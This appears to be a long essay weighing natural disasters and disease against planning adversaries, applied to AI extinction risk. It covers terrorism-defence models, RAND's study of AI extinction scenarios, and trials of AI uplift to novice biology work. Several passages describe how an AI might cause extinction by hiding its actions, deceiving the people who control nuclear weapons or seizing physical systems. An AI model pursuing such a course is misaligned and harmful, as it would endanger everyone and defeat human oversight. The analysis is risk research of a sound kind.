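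Only susceptible hosts count towards the threshold. *Disease effects on reproduction can cause population cycles in seasonal environments* uses the same formula with the density of susceptible animals in place of *H*, so the disease slows when animals survive and become immune, as well as when they die. Public health has used the idea of a threshold for more than a century. Ronald Ross, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on malaria, realised that bringing the number of mosquitoes per person below a critical level would stop the disease, even if some mosquitoes survived.

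### When a disease can finish off its host

In the simplest models, a parasite with only one host species always dies out before its host. In *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (2005), de Castro and Bolker reviewed the ways this prediction can fail. The two that field studies cite most often are small populations and reservoirs.

A small population may die out by chance, through a few extra deaths or a bad breeding season. A reservoir, meaning another species or life stage that carries the infection without dying of it, keeps infecting the vulnerable species even when very few of that species are left. Infection can also come from the environment. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome in North American bats survives in the caves where they hibernate, so a bat can catch it even when there are hardly any other bats around.

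Transmission also may not depend on how dense the host population is. Animals look for mates even when mates are scarce, so a sexually transmitted disease can keep spreading in a sparse population. Its spread then depends on the proportion of hosts that are infected, and there is no threshold density below which it must die out.

This exception may apply to people. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* reports that blood-test data for a range of human diseases roughly fit an R0 that stays the same in populations of different sizes, possibly because people in a village have about as many close contacts as people in a city. If so, thinning out protects human populations less than the threshold formula suggests. The final-size relation may also underestimate how far a disease spreads, because it assumes that contacts with people who have died are not replaced.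 If the living replaced them with contacts with other living people, R would not fall as the population shrank for a disease that killed everyone it infected, because there would be no immune survivors to slow it down. A disease with a 50% fatality rate would still be slowed by a growing number of immune survivors.

Tasmanian devils are a test of this danger. A contagious cancer, which probably has no reservoir, spreads among them when they bite each other, mostly around mating. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (2006) warned that the cancer might therefore drive the devils extinct, although no pathogen confined to one host species was then known to have wiped out that host. The devils still survive, and McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, report that they can mount an immune response to the tumour and that genes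 linked to resistance have evolved rapidly, though they still regard the cancer as a threat to the species.

Evolution may rescue hosts from disease more often than from other dangers. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* compared simulated epidemics with physical stresses that permanently affect every individual, such as a harsher climate. Populations adapted in time more often when the threat was a disease, because the individuals an epidemic missed kept the population growing. This offers humans much less protection than it offers frogs, because human generations are long and an epidemic can circle the world in months.

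### Frogs and island rats

Chytridiomycosis, a fungal infection of amphibian skin, is the worst known wildlife disease. Using figures from a 2019 study by Ben Scheele and colleagues, McCallum and colleagues say it has caused more than 70 extinctions and endangered about 500 species, more harm than any other pathogen has done to vertebrates. Max Lambert and colleagues objected in a published comment that the study's data and methods were deficient, and that it was still unclear which species the fungus had harmed and how many. Scheele's team stood by its count. The exact number is uncertain, but the dispute was about the scale of the losses, not whether the fungus can devastate amphibians.

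The fungus has several features that let a disease outlast its host. It spreads through water. Tadpoles carry it in their mouthparts, and more tolerant frog species carry it without dying, so it can persist in a pond where a vulnerable species is almost gone. Genetic evidence traces it to the Korean peninsula, and the trade in live amphibians spread it around the world over the past century. Some affected species have since shown signs of recovery.

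Extinctions from disease seem to be much rarer among mammals. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* accepts only one study as properly identifying disease as the main cause of a mammal extinction. That study covers the two native rat species of Christmas Island, an isolated territory of 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean. In 1887, collectors described the rats as abundant. A ship probably brought black rats to the island in 1899, and people soon saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths. Nobody saw a native rat after 1905, and both species had apparently died out by 1908.

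A parasitologist who visited the island at the time suspected that fleas from the black rats had spread a blood parasite called a trypanosome. A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues tested 21 museum specimens for trypanosome DNA (*Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, 2008). They found it in six, from both black and native rats, and five of the six matched a trypanosome species common in black rats. Three native rats from before 1899 had none.

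The timing fits the disease explanation very well, but the samples are few. Both laboratories that retested specimens confirmed only three of the six positive results. All three early specimens belonged to the rarer of the two native species, because no early specimens of the other were available. The black rats could also have eaten the native rats or outcompeted them. Wyatt and colleagues doubt this, because black rats live alongside Pacific rats on eight of the Marshall Islands, and because the Christmas Island shrew, which was probably not susceptible to the parasite, survived until at least 1985. Since the native rats are extinct, nobody can test how deadly the parasite was to them.

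Such cases might be more common than they appear. McCallum and colleagues cite a review that attributed only 31 of 833 plant and animal extinctions to infectious disease, but they think biologists have undercounted these extinctions because a pathogen leaves few traces once its host is gone. For example, at least 12 species of Hawaiian land bird disappeared around the time avian malaria was first detected there, and several surviving species now live only at altitudes too cold for the disease to spread.

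Humans share some of these weaknesses. Wild birds carry influenza and rodents carry plague, so a human disease can have an animal reservoir, and ships and aircraft can spread it around the world. But humans are numerous and widespread. To cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone in a very wide range of environments, as *Extinction of the human species* points out, and people would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes both as catastrophes because humanity was able to recover. Nothing directs a natural virus to the people it has missed, though someone who engineered a pathogen could release it in many places at once.

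### What 200,000 years of survival show

Earthquakes and storms can't reproduce, so the number of people they kill depends on how many are within reach. Only a few kinds of natural disaster can threaten people everywhere, mostly by putting so much dust or sulphur into the air that crops fail around the world. These disasters are rare. According to estimates collected in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and the vast lava eruptions that scientists have linked to mass extinctions occur once every 20 to 30 million years.

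Smaller supereruptions, which throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, may happen as often as once every 17,000 years, although an older estimate was once every 1.1 million years. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years was about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it drastically reduced the human population, but this is controversial. Archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

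Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assess the extinction risk from all natural causes together, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. This covers hazards that nobody has thought of, which adding up the known ones would miss. Suppose that natural causes together give humanity a constant yearly extinction risk of λ. Its chance of surviving for *t* years is then exp(−λ*t*). If λ is 1 in 87,000 and *t* is 200,000, this is exp(−2.3), or about 10%. If λ is 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long is less than one in a million.

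The paper concludes that the true risk is very probably below 1 in 14,000 a year and likely below 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 1 in 870 per century. The 10% is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year. This differs from the probability that the risk is that high, which also depends on how plausible different levels of risk were to begin with.

A longer survival record lowers the upper bound on extinction risk. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, which would lower the bound to 1 in 870,000 a year. But this treats the whole genus as a single survivor, though most of its species have died out. The 200,000-year figure is safer because it covers only our own species.

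One objection is that people could never have observed their own extinction. Anyone who studies the human past must belong to a species that survived it, however dangerous it was. Perhaps humanity faced a high risk of extinction every year and was lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a species that survived a very dangerous world by luck would usually have a short history. Suppose extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took a million years to appear. Almost every species would die out before it had scientists. In the rare exceptions, science would have appeared after about 1,000 years on average, so a past of 200,000 years would still be strong evidence against such a high risk. When the team modelled the arrival of science as a single chance event, allowing for the bias raised their upper bounds by less than a factor of two.

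The reply fails if science can't appear early. If it always takes close to 200,000 years, every species with scientists will have a long past, however high the risk was. The authors find this implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. However, early art doesn't show that science could also have appeared early. Farming began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that the climate may have held back some of the later steps for everyone.

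Evidence from other species mostly avoids this problem, because their extinctions had little effect on whether human scientists would exist. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. All three are consistent with the bound for humans.

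The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over human history. It leaves out nuclear war and engineered pathogens, which our ancestors never faced, and it can be too low for natural dangers that modern life has made worse. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed in one valley, and a government might mistake a small asteroid strike for a nuclear attack and retaliate. But the bound still limits plausible estimates of the risk that natural disease will end humanity. For that risk to exceed 1 in 1,000 per year, modern conditions would have to have made it at least 14 times as high as it used to be.

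Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and they admit that judging human-made risks involves far more speculation than judging natural ones.

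For the same reason, the bound is little help in estimating the risk from AI. AI did not exist for almost all of the 200,000 years, so its extinction risk could be higher or lower than the natural risk. But the bound weakens the argument that natural threats deserve priority over AI as *extinction* risks because they have killed so many people. Those deaths are compatible with a very low chance of extinction. They are still a very good reason to worry about catastrophes short of extinction, such as the Black Death, which happened within the same 200,000 years.

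### Violence is different

Violence involves intelligence, unlike germs and earthquakes. Soldiers and murderers can anticipate what their victims will do and plan for it, and even someone who kills suddenly in a fight can see the victim and respond to what the victim does. Critics who list violence alongside germs and earthquakes are still right that it has killed vast numbers of people without superhuman intelligence.

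The figures for 2025 include much planned killing. One-sided attacks on civilians killed about 76,500 of the 244,600 people who died, according to Mediafax's *Lumea fierbe. Numărul războaielor a ajuns la cel mai ridicat nivel*, a Romanian news report on the Uppsala data. Such attacks killed more than five times as many people as in 2024, and massacres after a paramilitary alliance captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher accounted for much of the increase. The deadliest war was between Russia and Ukraine, with at least 94,700 deaths.

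That war also shows attackers changing their methods. Russian drone attacks rose by 150% in 2025 and became harder to intercept, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine world’s deadliest conflict in 2025 despite US-brokered peace talks, analysis finds*, which uses figures from ACLED, a group that monitors conflicts. Russia now regularly sends hundreds of drones in one night and particularly targets energy infrastructure. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can choose to destroy a power station because a city depends on it.

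Better weapons have also made violence capable of much greater destruction. *Extinction of the human species* notes that science and technology have produced nuclear bombs and the tools to coordinate their use on a wide scale, and it predicts that further breakthroughs will allow even more devastating weapons. A prehistoric war party could kill only the people it could reach on foot, but physicists and engineers have since made it possible for nuclear-armed states to kill millions of people on another continent within an hour.

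Mass killing doesn't always require advanced weapons. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and clubs murdered at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. But the killing depended on organisation, with officials and militias directing it and radio broadcasts encouraging people to take part. Rwanda therefore doesn't contradict the claim that planning and communication make people deadlier.

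A critic can fairly answer that all of this required only ordinary human intelligence. The people who ordered the worst massacres were not the cleverest of their time, and they depended on thousands of others to obey them. Intelligence can also restrain violence, through courts, diplomacy and trade. Semafor cites Pinker's argument that humanity has become less violent and wars rarer, although anthropologists dispute it and recent figures have moved the other way. The history of violence therefore doesn't show that a more intelligent agent will kill more people, but it does show that planning, cooperation and technology let an agent who wants to kill do far more damage. This supports the case for AI risk more than the objection to it.

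Violence has also been limited in different ways from disease. An epidemic can end because too few people are left to infect, but a war ends when one side wins or gives up, or when the losses are more than its leaders will accept. Most of those leaders wanted land, power or revenge, and they expected to be alive afterwards with subjects to rule and soldiers to feed. That gave them a reason for restraint, which an attacker has only while it needs other people.

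## How defending against a planner differs from defending against chance

Governments have to protect people from both hurricanes and terrorists, often out of the same budget. In the United States, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005 made this problem urgent, and several risk analysts tried to work out how the best defence changes when an attacker can see it. Their work is mostly mathematical models, so it shows what follows if an attacker plans well but doesn't measure how well real attackers plan.

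### Where to put sixteen units of defence

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares two versions of a problem in which a defender divides a limited resource among several sites. In one version chance decides which site gets hit, and in the other an adversary decides. In the paper's model, each extra unit of defence at a site does as much good as the one before. The defender should then concentrate on the sites where a unit achieves the most if the threat is chance, but spread the resource to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an adversary.

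Suppose that target A can lose 100 and target B can lose 50. The defender has 16 units, and each one removes 5% of the original loss at its target, which is 5 at A or 2.5 at B. If a storm is equally likely to hit either target, each unit prevents twice as much expected loss at A, so the defender should put all 16 there. A storm would then cause a loss of 20 at A or 50 at B, so the expected loss is 35.

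An attacker who sees this arrangement strikes B and does 50 of damage. Moving units to B reduces the damage there but increases it at A, so the defender does best when the two are equal. With *x* units at A, this means:

100 − 5*x* = 50 − 2.5(16 − *x*)

The solution is *x* = 12. With 12 units at A and 4 at B, the attacker does 40 of damage at either target.

| Units at A | Units at B | Loss if A is hit | Loss if B is hit | Expected loss from chance | Loss from an attacker who can see |
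|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 16 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 12 | 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10.7 | 5.3 | 46.7 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 46.7 |

The last row gives A twice as many units as B because A is worth twice as much. This split does worse than the 12–4 split against both kinds of threat. Golany and colleagues point out that neither of their best policies matches the common practice of dividing resources proportionally.

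If the threat turns out to be a storm, a defender who prepared for an attacker does worse, because the 12–4 split loses 40 on average instead of 35. Let *q* be the probability that the threat is an attacker who can see the defences. The 16–0 split then loses 35 + 15*q* on average, while the 12–4 split loses 40 either way, so spreading the defences is better if *q* is more than one-third. Someone who thinks a threat probably won't plan may therefore still have good reason to prepare for one that does.

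Hiding the defences would not help much here. Even if the defender chose a split at random and kept it secret, an attacker who knew the average split could still do at least 40 of damage on average. Real defenders also have several kinds of resource, such as guards and fences, which work better at some sites than at others. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) models this as a game in which whatever one side gains, the other loses.

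### An attacker is not a faulty valve

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security treated attackers' decisions much like chance events when it assessed the risk from deliberate releases of 28 biological agents. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* explains that the department borrowed its method from nuclear reactor safety. Analysts draw a tree of possible events and give each branch a probability, then multiply the probabilities along a path to get the chance of that sequence. The department's tree had 17 stages, several of them decisions by the terrorists, such as which target to attack. Experts supplied probabilities for these decisions, much as an engineer might estimate how often a valve sticks.

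In a 2008 report, a US National Research Council committee said the assessment's treatment of terrorist decisions as purely random was a fundamental problem, although it considered the same approach appropriate for natural disasters. Terrorists adjust their tactics to exploit any weakness they can see, whereas a valve doesn't stick more often because the repair crew is inspecting a different one. Analysts should therefore derive the probability of a given attack by working out how terrorists would respond to the defences they face, given their goals and resources.

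According to the National Academies, the department's probabilities for terrorist decisions also didn't depend on how much harm an attack would do. If one kind of attack had become much deadlier, the model's terrorists would have been no more likely to choose it.

In the example of A and B, experts might correctly report that past attackers struck the two targets equally often. The defender would then put all 16 units at A and the next attacker would strike B, so relying on the experts' figure would make it inaccurate. The committee similarly said that after a first attack, all the assumptions in the assessment would change. It proposed, as one alternative, a model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then reacts with whatever the investment has made available.

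The committee advised the government not to use the assessment until the department had corrected it, partly because of how it treated attackers. The committee also found mathematical errors, and models of disease spread that were more detailed than the available data could support. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make a broader objection to the method. They think methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism because terrorists can research their options before deciding what to do.

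### An attacker can try harder, or give up

The attacker in the example chooses only where to strike. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, also let the attacker choose how much effort to make. In one of their illustrations, the probability that an attack succeeds is:

*P* = *a*/[10(*a* + *d* + *c*)]

Here *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the defender's investment and *c* is how secure the target was to begin with. If success is worth *u* to the attacker and each unit of effort costs 1, the attacker chooses *a* to make *uP* − *a* as large as possible. The best choice is the point where one more unit of effort would cost as much as it gains:

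*a* = √[*u*(*d* + *c*)/10] − *d* − *c*

If this comes out below zero, the attacker makes no effort at all.

Take a target with *c* = 1 that is worth 500 to the attacker. With no defence, the attacker puts in about 6.1 units of effort and succeeds 8.6% of the time. Now the defender invests 11.5 units. If the attacker's effort stayed the same, the chance of success would fall to 3.3%. But the attacker roughly doubles the effort, to 12.5 units, and the chance falls only to 5%. The defence still helps, but only about two-thirds as much as a calculation with a fixed threat would predict.

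The result is different if the target is worth only 25 to the attacker. With no defence, the attacker makes a small effort and succeeds 3.7% of the time. If the defender invests just 1.5 units, the attack is no longer worth attempting, and the chance of success falls to zero. If the attacker's effort were fixed, the same investment would reduce the chance only to 1.9%. A hurricane can't be deterred, so a threat that plans is sometimes easier to deal with than one that doesn't. Zhuang and Bier also find that the defender usually does better by advertising its investments than by hiding them, because an attacker has to know about a defence to be deterred by it.

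Deterrence depends on what the attacker wants and how much it would have to give up to attack. An AI system that stood to gain a great deal from taking control, and would give up very little by trying again, would be more like the attacker with a prize of 500. One with modest goals and a lot to lose might never try.

Having more targets usually helps the attacker, who can move on to whatever the defender has neglected. In one of Zhuang and Bier's numerical examples, a single target is worth protecting against terrorists but not against natural disasters. Adding a second target that the attacker values much more draws the attacker away from the first, which the defender should then protect against disasters instead. More targets can also lead to an attack that would not otherwise happen, because an attacker who likes to gamble on very large damage may strike several targets together when none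 would be worth attacking alone. Zhuang and Bier suggest that this may help explain why the 9/11 hijackers chose four targets.

The paper's conclusion from this favours the critics of AI priority. Protecting many targets against terrorists is often poor value, because the terrorists can attack somewhere else. The paper therefore suggests that the Department of Homeland Security may have been wrong to emphasise terrorism so strongly over natural disasters.

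The example of A and B gives a similar result. Each of the first ten units of money goes to A, where it reduces the attacker's damage by 5 and the expected damage from a storm by 2.5. After that, an attacker would do equal damage at either target, so the defender has to protect both, and each further unit reduces the attacker's damage by only about 1.7. A unit spent at A still reduces the expected storm damage by 2.5. So defending against an attacker can be a worse use of the next unit even when the attacker is the more dangerous threat.

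But this conclusion is about fortifying individual targets. Zhuang and Bier say that it doesn't apply to measures that protect many targets at once, such as intelligence work and border security. Much AI safety research is more like these broader measures, because it tries to stop a hostile system from existing. Other measures work against both kinds of threat. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) adds this option to the choice between protection against terrorism and protection against disasters. For example, a system that detects outbreaks early is useful whether a disease came from a bat or a laboratory.

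### Natural selection adapts without planning

Pathogens fall somewhere between storms and terrorists, because they can adapt to our defences without planning to. When a patient takes an antibiotic, it kills most of the bacteria, and any that carry a protective mutation multiply and take over. Viruses escape immunity in much the same way. As more people become immune to the common variants, variants that their antibodies recognise poorly gain an advantage, which is one reason manufacturers keep changing the flu vaccine.

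Given enough time, selection can look a lot like strategy. In the earlier 16–0 split, a strike causes a loss of 20 at A and 50 at B. Suppose the threat is a pathogen with two strains, one for each target, and each strain reproduces in proportion to the damage it does. If the strains start out equally common, B's strain makes up 71% of the pathogen after one round, 86% after two and 94% after three. The expected loss rises from 35 to 41, then 46, then 48, approaching the 50 that an attacker who chose B would cause immediately. With the 12–4 split, both strains do the same damage, so their shares don't change.

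The example overstates the danger from the pathogen because it equates doing damage with reproducing. Selection favours strains that spread, and killing the host often doesn't help them spread. Selection can also act only on variants that already exist, so it can't adapt a pathogen to a drug that doctors haven't used yet.

HIV treatment takes advantage of evolution's inability to plan ahead. Doctors give patients several drugs at once, because a virus that resists only one of them still can't multiply well. Suppose one virus in 10 million happens to resist any given drug, and resistance to each drug requires a separate mutation. Then only one virus in 10²¹ would resist three drugs. Giving the drugs one after another would let the virus acquire resistance in three much easier steps. A human designer who knew about all three drugs could aim for all three changes from the start, without needing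 each one to help the virus on its own.

Natural disease is a poor guide to what a hostile planner could do with disease. Critics are right that pathogens adapt without intelligence and have defeated some very clever defences. But it is only by accident that a natural pathogen does little harm until it has spread widely, or combines with another that makes up for its weaknesses.

### How a disaster reaches the last survivors

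Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, researchers who were then at Oxford, divided extinction into three stages in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). A disaster has to start, grow to a global scale and then kill everyone who is left. The chance of extinction is the product of three probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(disaster starts) × P(it becomes global) × P(it kills everyone)

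Each probability after the first assumes that the disaster has passed the previous stage. People can try to prevent a disaster, respond before it becomes global, or make sure that some people survive it. Halving any of the three probabilities halves the total probability.

Outbreaks of influenza and plague have started and spread across continents many times, so the critics' examples are strong evidence about the first two stages. They are much weaker evidence about the last stage, because no disaster has ever passed it. Planning could also make the most difference at that stage.

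If a disaster could leave survivors only in 1,000 isolated communities, and each had an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that none escaped would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten communities would survive, and an unintelligent threat could not find out where they were.

Now suppose that an attacker can locate the survivors and strike again, and that each community has the same 1% chance of escaping the second strike. A community's chance of surviving both strikes is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that no community survives is about 90%. A third strike raises that chance to 99.9%. The increase comes from the attacker's ability to find the survivors and strike them again, not from a better weapon.

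These figures depend heavily on how well the later strikes work. Survivors will be on their guard, and the attacker may have lost much of its equipment and electricity in the collapse. If a second strike kills only half of the communities it targets, the chance that none survives is less than 1%. Striking again is decisive only if the attacker can still reach people after society has broken down.

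A planner could seek out the last survivors, but an unintelligent disaster that ruins the whole planet could reach them too. After a large enough asteroid strike, for example, the same failed harvests would threaten all the survivors, so their chances of survival would no longer be independent of each other.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to prove themselves wrong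 by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate to kill everyone. They did not consider whether an AI would try to do so.

They concluded that nuclear weapons probably wouldn't be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not hit everyone directly. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's farmland. Such a war would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

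The team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat, though a single disease would have to be extraordinarily lethal. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99995% of 8 billion people to leave only 4,000. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably be made to kill nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, because the AI would have to infect them or kill them another way.

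In the team's view, ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise this production without international monitors noticing.

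According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it, since it would have to continue after society began to collapse

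The team concluded that an AI without all four capabilities would fail. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, and all would be immensely difficult to carry out. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) summarises the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if people gave it that aim, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

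Both sides can find support in this. Critics can say that a team that took the danger seriously concluded that killing everyone would be very hard, and that Vermeer regards pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns. He opposes shutting down AI development over a highly uncertain danger, because people care about AI's benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and investment in AI safety research. Most of these measures would help even if no AI ever turned against people.

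Defenders of AI priority can answer that the RAND team expected to find no plausible scenario and ended up with two, and that neither would happen without someone or something planning it. An unintelligent threat can't set out to hide the production of a gas or go after isolated communities. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, complains that the short public commentary on the report was more sceptical than the report itself. It points out that the report treats as serious the risks that an AI could bring about nuclear war by deceiving the people who have authority over the weapons, or by gaining control of the weapons without permission. According to the reply, the RAND team denied these were existential risks only because it thought a single nuclear winter was unlikely to cause extinction.

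RAND's study looked at three known threats, and a superintelligence might come up with a fourth that nobody has thought of. This doubt is fair but can't count for much, because no study could rule out an unknown method. A more important limit is that RAND asked only about extinction. If an AI kept a few million people alive but powerless, that would still be an existential catastrophe.

### Hands, factories and defenders with AI

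Critics reply that planning is of little use without physical means. A system that knows where the last survivors are hiding still needs a physical way to reach them. Richards and colleagues made a version of this point, and RAND's requirements support it, because two of the four concern control of physical systems and survival without human maintenance.

One difference is that planners often use means that belong to other people. The 9/11 hijackers carried small blades and used other people's airliners as weapons. An AI might pay people, deceive them or take over equipment through the software that runs it, and many of those who helped might not know what they were working on. But any helper might become suspicious and talk, and a plan that involved running chemical plants for years would need a great many helpers. This risk of exposure would offer protection only while an AI needed human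 labour.

The critics also point out that defenders can plan, so it would be unfair to imagine a brilliant attacker facing people who never adjust. Humanity starts with nearly all of the world's laboratories, power stations and soldiers, and will have its own AI to look for new diseases and computer intrusions. In the terrorism models, the defender is as rational as the attacker and often benefits from moving first.

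Defenders have another advantage when the threat is extinction, which the models of terrorism leave out. A terrorist can pick the weakest target, but an attacker who wants to kill everyone has to defeat even the strongest refuge. Suppose there were 20 well-stocked refuges, each with enough people to rebuild the population and an independent 50% chance of holding out. Humanity would die out only if all 20 failed, and the chance of that would be about one in a million.

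A planner would try to make the refuges fail together, by ruining the climate for all of them or tampering with a supply they share. An AI that wanted control rather than extinction wouldn't have to defeat every refuge. It could look for the weakest point in a government or power grid, as the attackers in the terrorism models do, and leave the survivors alone as long as they couldn't threaten it.

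Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the kind of attack. Once someone has found a software fault, a fix can reach millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine takes much longer to test, manufacture and give to billions of people, even if an AI designs it in an afternoon. Defensive AI also has to be trustworthy. If developers trained it in the same way as the system it is supposed to stop, both may have learned the same unintended goals. Using systems from several developers would reduce this danger, provided their training methods differed.

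## How AI can kill through pathogens, weapons and simple failures

RAND's team asked how an AI might kill everyone, but a person could instead supply the aim and the plan, and use AI only for the parts too difficult to do alone. Software can also kill people without anyone intending it, if it fails in a system that many lives depend on.

None of this requires superintelligence, so the objection from unintelligent threats does little to weaken this part of the case. If anything, the objection strengthens it. A virus can kill millions of people without any intelligence, so an AI that helps someone make one needn't be highly intelligent.

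Some critics of prioritising AI risk accept this. Richards and colleagues call mass death from the misuse of lesser AI "a real possibility". The economics writer Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, says he fears AI-assisted bioterrorism most. He ranks it above a robot uprising, partly because he expects AI to need people to do its physical work for years to come.

### What AI adds to a biological attack

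Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs knowledge, materials and laboratory skill. Language models can clearly help with the knowledge. It is harder to find out whether they help a beginner do the laboratory work, and the largest trial so far found little sign that they do.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had eight weeks to complete five tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

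The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

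Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have lowered novices' success rate somewhat, or more than doubled it.

The trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a single project, which are some of the hardest parts of a real attack.

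Some people took the result to confirm that hands-on skill, which text can't easily teach, is a strong barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, questioned this after studying the participants' AI conversations and notebooks. In one task, people had to choose the right genetic material on a computer before assembling it at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having requested the right material, but only 12 completed the task, which suggests that most failed at the bench. However, many of the 56 had also requested the wrong material and then used it, and only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

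The models had often given these participants bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes. That makes the trial a poor guide to what current models can do. But people who chose the right material may also have been more careful in the lab, so the 41% might not apply to everyone else. No published laboratory trial has shown that novices do better with the newer models.

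The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported larger effects. It found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) also found that AI substantially helped novices with biology tasks on a computer. These findings are compatible with the trial, because writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out.

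The institute also says that novices using AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. This is harder to reconcile with the trial, but it doesn't show that novices succeed more often because of AI. More recently, the institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). This is a reason for some caution about how far the 2026 models have improved, though designing a plasmid is harder than choosing the parts for one.

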